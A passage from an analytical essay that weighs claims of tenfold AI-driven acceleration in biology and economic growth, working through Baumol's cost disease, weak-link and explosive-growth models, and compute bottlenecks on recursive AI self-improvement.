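More intelligence would help most with projects like Mojica's, which used existing data and mainly required his time. Van der Oost's project also needed a laboratory and staff, and a thousand such projects would need a thousand times as much of both.

### Whether the rest keeps pace

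Even if major discoveries come ten times as fast, progress as a whole rises tenfold only if the rest of biology speeds up too. Amodei says that major discoveries drive more than half of progress. If they accounted for exactly half, and the other half did not speed up, progress as a whole would rise less than tenfold.

If progress from the accelerated half simply adds to progress from the unchanged half, a year brings 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 years of progress. If each advance needs both halves, for example a new tool and then a long study that uses it, a year's worth of progress takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 years, so the total speeds up only 1.8 times, in line with Amdahl's law. Over ten years, the first case gives 55 years of progress, just inside Amodei's range of 50 to 100, and the second gives about 18.

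The table shows what happens when the other half also speeds up.

| Speed-up of everything else | Total if the halves add | Total if each step needs both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 times | 6 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 5 times | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10 |

Attributing a larger share of progress to the major discoveries raises the totals less than one might expect. If they drove 80% of progress and the rest stayed the same, the totals would be 8.2 and 3.6.

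The estimate therefore depends on the fourth premise, that everything else mostly follows. If this means that the other work cannot happen without the new tools, it is plausible, but that work can still be slow. That reading leads to the right-hand column, where the slow part matters most. Amodei's tenfold estimate requires the rest of biology to keep up with the discoveries. After Zhang and Church published in January 2013, nearly eleven years passed before a regulator approved a treatment based on CRISPR, and clinical trials took up only part of that time.

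The first premise also does not fit well with the fourth. A discovery can drive a definite share of progress only if the separate contributions can be added together. If a treatment needs both a tool and ten years of follow-up work, removing either one would prevent the treatment, so either could be given all of the credit.

Amodei would not accept the first row of the table, because powerful AI as he describes it would also do the follow-up work. But he does not estimate how much faster that work would go. His stated reasons all concern the major discoveries, and the table shows that the speed of the follow-up work matters more when each step needs both.

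### What biologists say limits the field

McCarty agrees with Amodei that broadly useful tools matter most, but he reverses the fourth premise. He argues that tools such as CRISPR ultimately come from a deeper understanding of how cells work, which comes from ordinary experiments, so slow experiments would also limit how fast new tools arrive. He calls many of today's bottlenecks biophysical rather than computational, and cites the biologist Sam Rodriques's view that slow experiments limit the number of ideas anyone can test.

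McCarty's evidence is how little biologists can predict. When they move a plant gene into *E. coli*, they don't know whether the bacterium will make a working protein until they try it, and hundreds of the bacterium's own genes have no known function. When researchers deleted a gene called *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. A smarter biologist might predict more from existing data, but McCarty doubts the data are good enough. He hopes for a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments, but says biologists first have to measure far more about real cells.

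One of McCarty's examples fits Amodei's view better than his own. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping every connection in a mouse's brain would take 17 years and cost $10 billion. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research group, hopes to develop technology that could do it for under $100 million. If it succeeds, a better method will have made most of that spending unnecessary, which is how Amodei expects intelligence to get around a shortage of data. McCarty thinks people could remove these bottlenecks without AI, but probably faster with it.

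Researchers who use AI also disagree about where the time goes. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic and Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute, a research center in Seattle, point to analyzing data, labeling it and coordinating the work, which can stretch projects into years. Amodei assumes that this part of biology will follow by itself. If Cool and Huynh are right, AI would speed up the slow half as well, though both were announcing a partnership and the article reports their judgment rather than measurements. In *Arc Discoveries*, Collison describes three projects at the Arc Institute, a research organization he co-founded, that relied heavily on computation but also needed strong laboratory work, closely coordinated in one building.

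## Bottlenecks in models of economic growth

Even if biological research sped up tenfold, people would still spend most of their money on things it mostly does not supply, such as housing, care and food. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how fast a whole economy grows when some parts improve much faster than others.

### The sector that does not improve

William Baumol explained the basic problem in 1967. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and produces two things, manufactured goods and care for children and the sick. At first, a worker produces one unit of either in a year. Productivity in manufacturing then doubles every decade, but a carer can look after no more people than before. Households want one unit of goods with each unit of care, and both sectors pay the same wage because workers can move between them.

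| Year | Workers in manufacturing | Workers in care | Units of goods and of care | Price of goods, in units of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 1/4 |
| 30 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 1/8 |
| 50 | 3 | 97 | 97 | 1/32 |

Manufacturing improves as fast in the fifth decade as in the first, but the economy's growth falls from 33% in the first decade to 3% in the fifth. By then, factories employ so few people that saving more of their labor adds little to growth. Manufacturing's share of workers and its share of spending both fall from half to 3%. Carers work exactly as they did before, but their employers have to match factory wages, so care becomes 32 times as expensive relative to goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

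The example assumes that households never accept more goods in place of care, so σ is 0. At σ = 0.5, manufacturing shrinks more slowly, but growth still ends up at the pace of the care sector. At σ = 2, the share of spending on goods instead rises to 89% in 30 years, and growth approaches the pace of manufacturing.

Farming followed the first pattern. It employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, though farms produce far more. Computers seem to be following it too. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the price of computing fell faster than its use grew. The data come from 2024, so they leave out much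 of the recent spending on AI chips.

### Automating a growing share of tasks

In Baumol's example, machines never take over the carers' work. Aghion and colleagues let machines move into new tasks, using the weak-link production function that they proposed in 2017. Output depends on a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1:

Y = A · [∫ X_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with σ below 1 and so ρ below 0

X_i is the amount of task i that gets done, the integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks, and A is overall productivity. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. If the economy spreads its capital K evenly over the machines' tasks and its labor L evenly over the people's tasks, the formula becomes:

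Y = A · [β^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is a CES function of capital and labor whose weights change as β rises. Automation spreads capital over more tasks, leaving less for each, and concentrates workers on fewer tasks. If 100 workers share 50 tasks, each task has two workers. If machines take over 25 of those tasks, each remaining task has four. As long as the tasks people do are the scarce ones, having more workers on each raises output.

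Growth can stay steady even though automation never stops. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, and saving keeps capital growing in step with output. Output per worker then eventually grows at this rate, even if A never changes:

Growth rate = x / (1 − σ)

If x is 1% and σ is 0.5, output per worker grows by 2% a year, the average rate for US income per person since 1880, and capital's share of income settles at a constant level. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Charles Jones (2026) raises the pessimistic possibility that AI will only keep growth from slowing. Electricity, engines and the internet may have done the same, since they never pushed growth above 2% for long.

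Growth speeds up if x, the share of remaining tasks automated each year, rises. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, increasing x from 1% to 5% would raise the growth rate from 2% to 10%. If automation stops while people still do some of the tasks, growth falls back to the rate at which productivity (A) improves, because those tasks limit total output.

If machines take over every task, β equals 1 and the formula reduces to Y = A · K. Output then grows at s · A − δ, where s is the share of output that the economy invests and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year (A = 0.4), the economy invests 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out, growth is 3%. If A doubles, growth rises to 11%, and if A doubles again, to 27%. In an ordinary economy, higher productivity raises the level of output, but here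 it also raises the growth rate, so steady technical progress makes growth accelerate.

A singularity, in the economists' sense, is a path on which output becomes infinite by a definite date. In reality some limit outside the model would stop it first. It can happen when machines help to produce new ideas as well as goods. Take a case where σ is 1, so that no task is strictly essential, and write the two relationships as:

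Output = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

New ideas per year = K^b · A^φ

The exponents a and b are capital's weights in producing goods and ideas. φ (phi) is negative if each advance makes the next one harder. Output then becomes infinite in finite time if:

[1/(1 − a)] · [b/(1 − φ)] > 1

The first fraction measures how strongly better ideas raise output once the extra output pays for more machines, and the second measures how strongly more machines raise the stock of ideas. Jones and Tonetti use a φ of −2, an estimate that ideas get harder to find fairly quickly. With that value, a and b must both exceed 0.75 if they are equal. Capital earned about 42% of US business income in 2023, far below that threshold. When σ is below 1, a high capital share is not enough, because the remaining human tasks would become relatively scarcer and capital's share would fall again.

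### Signs in the historical record

In a paper first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in US data. He reasoned that if computers were becoming good substitutes for labor, productivity growth should speed up, capital should grow faster than output, and capital's share of income should rise towards 100%. Most of the signs he tested for were absent. Some measures, including capital's share, were moving in the predicted direction, but at a pace that put a singularity about a century or more away.

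His data are older than today's AI systems. The tests may also miss a coming acceleration. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth rises for decades while capital's share of income stays between 36% and 38%.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has already contributed to growth. They looked at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra machines and hours of work do not explain. In their model, its growth depends mainly on how fast people and machines improve at the tasks they do:

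Productivity growth = people's improvement + capital's income share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For US business since 1950, the terms are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. The first term on the right, which covers improvement in people and every other source of productivity growth besides machines, is close to zero. One suggested comparison is between a college graduate of 1950 and one of today, both without computers. Today's graduate is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices. Almost all of the growth came from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

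Switching a task to machines doesn't raise productivity by itself, because a firm makes the switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never moved beyond the third of tasks they did that year. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing.

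The weakest part of this accounting is the measure of automation. No one records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the tasks essential to each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about 33% of tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over nearly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and the main result no longer holds. At σ = 0.5 instead of their 0.3, freezing automation would have eliminated 134% of productivity growth, meaning productivity would have fallen.

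The figures have also changed between drafts. The January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more across all the industries they studied, and the March draft puts it at 3 or more. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes only around half of past economic growth to automation. All three versions support the view that automation mattered a great deal, but they don't establish a precise number.

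### Unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti use the ceiling formula to work out what would happen if AI could write unlimited software for free tomorrow. They set s to software's share of GDP, about 2%.

| Work that becomes free and unlimited | Share of GDP | Rise in GDP at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

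The second row assumes that half of all wages, or a third of GDP, pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer. GDP still rises by less than a fifth at their preferred σ, because the other two thirds of the economy does not change.

The calculation estimates the gain from more of the software the economy already buys, with the same firms, workers and equipment. It leaves out what displaced programmers would produce in other jobs. It also leaves out any discoveries that free software would make possible, and a discovery like the implosion design at Los Alamos could be worth far more than software's 2%. The example is therefore a strong objection to the claim that automating programming would transform the economy by itself, but a weaker one to Amodei's claim about a system that also does research.

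Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast for ten years of AI is smaller still, but he calculated it differently, multiplying the share of work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and he expected firms to find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within a decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14.4% on those tasks, productivity rises by roughly 0.7% over the whole decade.

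Jones and Tonetti put Acemoglu's forecast at less than 0.1 percentage points of added productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. This tenfold difference from similar reasoning shows how much the forecast depends on its inputs. Acemoglu was also estimating the effects of AI much like the systems of 2024, not of powerful AI. If AI reached every task but still cut costs by only 14%, productivity would rise by just 14%, so a large effect requires machines that do the work far more cheaply.

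### How long the last human tasks take

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti let the economy spend part of its output on research. Research makes machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points in every industry, the figure for the computer industry. Both scenarios assume that σ is 0.3, that people improve by 0.5% a year at their own tasks, and that the economy invests 20% of its output.

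The table uses the newer figures from Jones's talk in May 2026. It compares income per person with what it would have been if growth had stayed at 2% a year.

| Scenario | Growth in 2040 | Income in 2040 | Income in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation continues as since 1950 | 2.3% | 1.04 times the trend | 1.15 times the trend |
| Every industry improves like computers | 13% | 3.2 times the trend | Infinite, unless people must always do some task |

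The March paper's figures were a little lower, with 13% extra income by 2060 in the first scenario and nearly 10% growth in 2040 in the second. The fast scenario begins with growth of more than 4% a year, a rate the US economy has not sustained.

Jones and Tonetti ran each scenario under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the first scenario, growth eventually explodes if machines can do everything and falls to 0.5% a year if they can't. But the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so even if full automation is coming, it would be almost invisible in GDP for most of this century.

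Φ (capital phi) measures the strength of the loop. When Φ is below 1, each round of machine improvements leads to a smaller one, and growth settles at Φ · n / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the first scenario and about 2 in the second. If the population grows by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth will eventually reach 19% a year, but so slowly that it is only about 2.5% in 2075. A small error in Φ can also change the long-run rate greatly, since 0.90 would give 9% and any value above 1 would make growth explode.

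Much of the delay comes from the time machines need to go from doing 81% of tasks to 97%, leaving only the permanently human 3%. If they take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, this takes about 90 years. At 4%, the computer industry's pace, it takes about 45. To reach 97% within Amodei's ten years, they would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, roughly ten times the historical rate.

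If they did, labor would become concentrated on so few tasks that it could support growth of about 30% a year for that decade at σ = 0.3. Equipment would be the next obstacle. If the economy invests 20% of its output, capital worth 2.5 years of output grows by only 3% a year after wear and tear, so investment would have to rise enormously or machines would have to improve very quickly.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarizes a recent essay in which Charles Jones argues that AI's effects on growth will be modest in the medium term, though he accepts that its abilities will keep growing very rapidly. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

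### When labor can grow like capital

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI could break the usual pattern by letting an economy accumulate labor. An economy can invest in more machines, but not directly in more people. If AI can do people's work, the economy can invest in workers as well, and all the main inputs can grow together. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises by at least 30% in a year, about ten times the normal rate. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century.

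The first argument combines new ideas with labor that can be accumulated. If an economy doubles its buildings, machines and AI workers, it can roughly double its output. Doubling research spending as well eventually raises productivity by about 25%, according to estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Output therefore grows to about 2.5 times its original level, while the inputs only double, and the larger output can pay for a faster expansion next time. The argument holds as long as doubling the physical inputs raises output by at least 61%. Jones and Tonetti make almost the same assumption about how hard ideas are to find, so the two pairs of economists don't disagree about that.

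In the second argument, cheap AI workers can speed up growth without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate that a human brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and work out that enough computing power to match it costs about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. If AI workers are as productive as American ones, output can grow by 30% a year as long as the economy invests at least 20% of it, which is about the share Western countries invest.

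This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy has to invest all of its output. Computing hardware was halving in price about every 2.5 years, so falling prices would make up for a tenfold underestimate in about eight years. If 30% of the chips and machines wore out each year, the required investment would double to 40% of output, a level that only a few fast-growing East Asian economies have reached. Chips that last three years wear out at about that rate. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots.

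The third argument assumes that some tasks stay with people, so it is the most direct reply to the weak-link models. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that AI supplies unlimited amounts of all the other tasks. If people keep 10% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold, compared with 10-fold under the ceiling formula. The results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu move all the workers and equipment that machines displace to the remaining tasks, while the software example leaves everyone else where they are. The table gives the rise in output under both assumptions.

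| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 3% | 4.5 | 150 | 33 | 1,100 |

At 10%, whether displaced workers can move to other jobs matters more than whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5. An accountant can become an electrician or a carer, but not in a month, so the actual figure is probably near the lower ones at first and nearer the higher ones after a decade or two. A 100-fold rise counts as explosive growth only if it happens within about 17 years.

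Erdil and Besiroglu point out several weaknesses themselves. The world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, so unlimited input was a long way off. If AI supplied only nine times as much input as people do, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They also found no good evidence for what share of tasks would stay with people, and no obvious reason it should be below 25%.

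### Regulation, energy and human company

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth. They take regulation seriously because training large models needs so much hardware that governments could find and control it. But they think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Better algorithms make the same capability cheaper every year, which makes control harder, and governments have a strong reason not to give up a technology that could multiply output and military strength. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which have spread despite treaties, rather than to nuclear power. They also cite Britain, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers for decades, and Britain had dropped the bans by the 1840s.

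The example is about keeping a technology from spreading to other countries, so it is less informative about domestic rules that require a person to do a particular task, such as supervising a hospital ward or running a clinical trial. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that such rules could create artificial bottlenecks. When σ is below 1, a few such rules in essential tasks would be enough to limit growth, and governments could enforce them without controlling AI itself.

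Energy and land are harder to multiply than computers, so they could limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu list both among their own reasons for not being confident in explosive growth, but they complain that people who raise this objection rarely say how much growth would still be possible.

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and roughly 100,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface. If energy use rose by 30% a year along with output, it would increase 14-fold in ten years and reach the total supply of sunlight after about 32. This rough calculation suggests that sunlight could support a decade or two of explosive growth, but the world would have to build enough capacity to supply 14 times today's energy within the first ten years. Energy accounts for about 6% of US spending. If its supply did not grow at all, the ceiling formula implies that unlimited amounts of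 everything else would raise output 17-fold at σ = 0.5 and threefold at σ = 0.3.

People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection often fails to take seriously an AI that can do what people do. They are probably right about many services, but part of the value of a visit from a friend or a football match is that people are involved, and better AI wouldn't change that. This preference would limit growth only if households insisted on buying such services in a fixed proportion to everything else, as they do in Baumol's example.

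### Whether an essential task remains

For Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, it is not a problem for growth if some work stays with people, as long as growth does not depend on it. He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing without limit, and supplementary work, which doesn't. People or computers can do any kind of work ω (omega):

Amount of work done = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

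L is the labor that people put into it, Q is the computing power, and α is the amount of computing power that replaces one unit of labor. Once computing power is plentiful enough, it takes over all the bottleneck work, so output can grow in line with computing power even if people keep some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) quotes his conclusion that "much of today's work may not be essential for future growth".

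Wages in his model approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, rather than falling to zero. But labor's share of income does go to zero. If the economy has 100 times as much computing power as it would take to do all its workers' work, people produce about 1% of output.

In the weak-link models, no work is supplementary, because every task is essential when σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will go on doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sports. In Restrepo's terms, wiring buildings is very likely a bottleneck, because new factories need it. Professional sport probably isn't, since machines can build more machines without it. Dementia care is harder to classify, because factories don't need it but people value it highly,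 and GDP measures what people value.

The long-run disagreement is therefore about whether any essential task will always require people. If none does, growth accelerates without limit in the models of Aghion and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti, and Erdil and Besiroglu. If one does, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at that task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) similarly attributes most of the disagreement to the weight that economists give to weak links. The argument may be so hard to settle because no economic data can show what future machines will be unable to do.

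Even a permanent weak link leaves room for a lot of growth. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, an economy in which people do only 3% of tasks, and machines do the rest at almost no cost, would have about 18 times today's income per person, even if people's own work didn't improve. That limit is high enough for the economy to grow tenfold. Over the five to ten years that Amodei considers, the speed of automation matters more than whether it is ever complete.

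Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labor by around 2030, and interprets Jones's calibration as implying the 2040s or later. In the blogger's view, the value of σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link, and energy becomes one of the new limits. The blogger also notes that the data used to estimate the historical rate of automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI. This criticism is fair, but the post's own evidence is mostly about cognitive tasks, and the blogger assumes that the trend will extend to physical ones.

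Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, a US defense research agency, ran a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. He also cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, with higher pay, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. Both examples involve systems built for a single purpose, so they are weaker evidence about a system that can learn any job. Measuring the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year would be the most direct way to tell which side is right. A rate near 2% would fit Jones and Tonetti's first scenario, and one near 17% would fit Amodei's decade.

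## Whether the ceiling applies to AI research itself

Machines would take over the remaining human tasks much faster if AI systems also did the research that improves AI. Amodei expects this to happen, but he writes in his tenth footnote that "its effect will be smaller than you might imagine", because factors other than intelligence will limit what smarter AI can achieve.

The footnote covers two questions, and Amodei argues only about one. He explains why laboratories and hospitals would limit even a very intelligent AI, but he does not address whether AI research has scarce inputs of its own. It clearly does, since a researcher with a new idea for training a model needs chips to test it.

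### Three reasons for diminishing returns

Economists describe the speed of research with a research production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this version for AI companies:

New efficiency per year = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to get the same capability from half the computing power. K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the work of researchers, whether human or artificial, and F is a CES function that combines K and L. θ is a constant. Returns to extra researchers can diminish for three reasons, and the formula has a separate term for each. The table shows the effect of each one alone on a company that suddenly has 100 times as many researchers.

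| Reason | Term | Effect of 100 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed complement | σ below 1 inside F | If σ is 0.5 and labor was a third of research spending, progress speeds up by less than 1.5 times |
| Duplicated effort | λ below 1 | If λ is 0.5, progress speeds up 10 times |
| Ideas getting harder to find | φ below 1 | Progress speeds up 100 times at first. If φ is 0, the growth rate then halves each time A doubles |

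Only the first reason puts a ceiling on the speed of research, so Amodei's argument depends on that one. With the other two, adding researchers always speeds up research, though by less and less.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the third effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated that maintaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

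The same figures also allow a more optimistic view of self-improving AI. Over those four decades, transistor counts doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If chips had done the research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, each doubling of effort would have led to about five more doublings. Ideas also get harder to find in the US economy as a whole, but much faster, so each doubling of effort leads only to the 25% rise in productivity mentioned earlier.

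### When the loop sustains itself

If AI can do everything a human researcher does, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so research labor (L) grows along with algorithmic efficiency (A). Whitfill and Wu ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the company bought no more chips. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor.

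| σ between compute and labor | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) · λ > 1, where γ is the weight on compute |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

The first condition holds exactly when λ / (1 − φ) exceeds 1. This ratio, usually called r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. It was about 5 for transistors and is about a third for the whole economy.

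If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, r is 2. When the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third takes 6, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. If φ is instead −0.5, r is two thirds, and the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months. Both cases assume that AI has replaced every human researcher, so full automation does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in 1965, thought it did.

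If σ is below 1, chips and researchers are complements, and an explosion requires φ above 1, meaning that each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. A fixed supply of chips would therefore stop the acceleration if σ is below 1.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) posed the question in similar terms before anyone had data on large AI companies. He called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability is gained by using thinking ability to build better minds. He wanted each side to write down its return curves so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. Part of his evidence was human evolution, in which our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years and the abilities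 they gained seem out of proportion to the extra tissue. But those ancestors did not design their own brains, so the example is some evidence of what extra intelligence can do and very little evidence of how fast anyone could reinvest it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a requirement that most economic models leave out. A company has to train, test and deploy a new model before that model can help with the next one. Growth can reach infinity on a definite date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each loop takes three months, and efficiency doubles in the first quarter, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third and so on, efficiency will always be finite, but after six quarters it will be two million times higher than at the start. A fixed loop time is more reassuring if each loop takes a year or two, because the same gains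 would then take much longer.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

σ could plausibly be above or below 1. Extra researchers can save compute by planning experiments more carefully, running small ones first and dropping bad ideas early. But they eventually have to test the surviving ideas on large models, and they cannot do that without chips.

Whitfill and Wu studied how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) behaved between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies raise compute per employee by more than 1% when the relative price of compute falls by 1%, σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

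Their second calculation accounts for models getting bigger. An experiment on a model close in size to a company's best one needs more compute every year, so they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without it. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, like pilots and planes.

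Neither estimate is solid. Together they rest on 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages and chip prices. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. By a later estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the first calculation as long as the true ratio stayed constant.

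The second calculation is more open to doubt. It sets research compute at a third of training compute, which implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and it also controls for training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong". If raw compute were what mattered, the first calculation's answer should have stayed the same after allowing for model size, but it changed completely.

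Even if experiments and researchers are strict complements, the compute that each experiment needs can fall. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as a constant, which leaves their conditions unchanged. But an AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small models would keep raising the ceiling.

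### Data, judgment and training runs

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list other inputs that could run short, including data. Researchers disagree about how much data matters. Some argue that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as cleaner text and better exercises for models to practice on. Others find that better algorithms get more out of the same data, so a shortage need not hold AI back. Some improvements to data can also be made only once, such as removing duplicated text.

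Human judgment is harder to assess. An AI might write code and run experiments well but lack taste, the researchers' term for skill at choosing research directions. Anthropic has compared its models with its own researchers on such decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researcher half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The comparison was not independent, and it covered single decisions, which are a small part of planning a year's research.

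Training compute could also be a bottleneck, because many algorithmic discoveries help large models more than small ones. One team estimates that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for models at the frontier but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with this formula:

Capability = min(A, T) · T

If training compute T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. However, researchers may have found mostly improvements that work at large scale because their employers kept building larger models. If chips became scarce, they might look for a different kind of improvement and find it.

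AI will probably also be better at some parts of AI research than others, which could cause short bursts of progress. If training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, overall efficiency only doubles. The burst then ends unless AI starts improving the other stage too.

Amodei's fourth factor, constraints from humans, also applies to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

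### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the dispute about σ by measuring the loop directly. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The first number, r, is set to 1 because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled every year. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in compute has added about 15 points to a model's score, or 6.5 in the formula's units. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's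 research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

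The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The table shows the threshold for the other estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their assumption that research inputs triple each year.

| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Required productivity gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (frontier models) | 18% |
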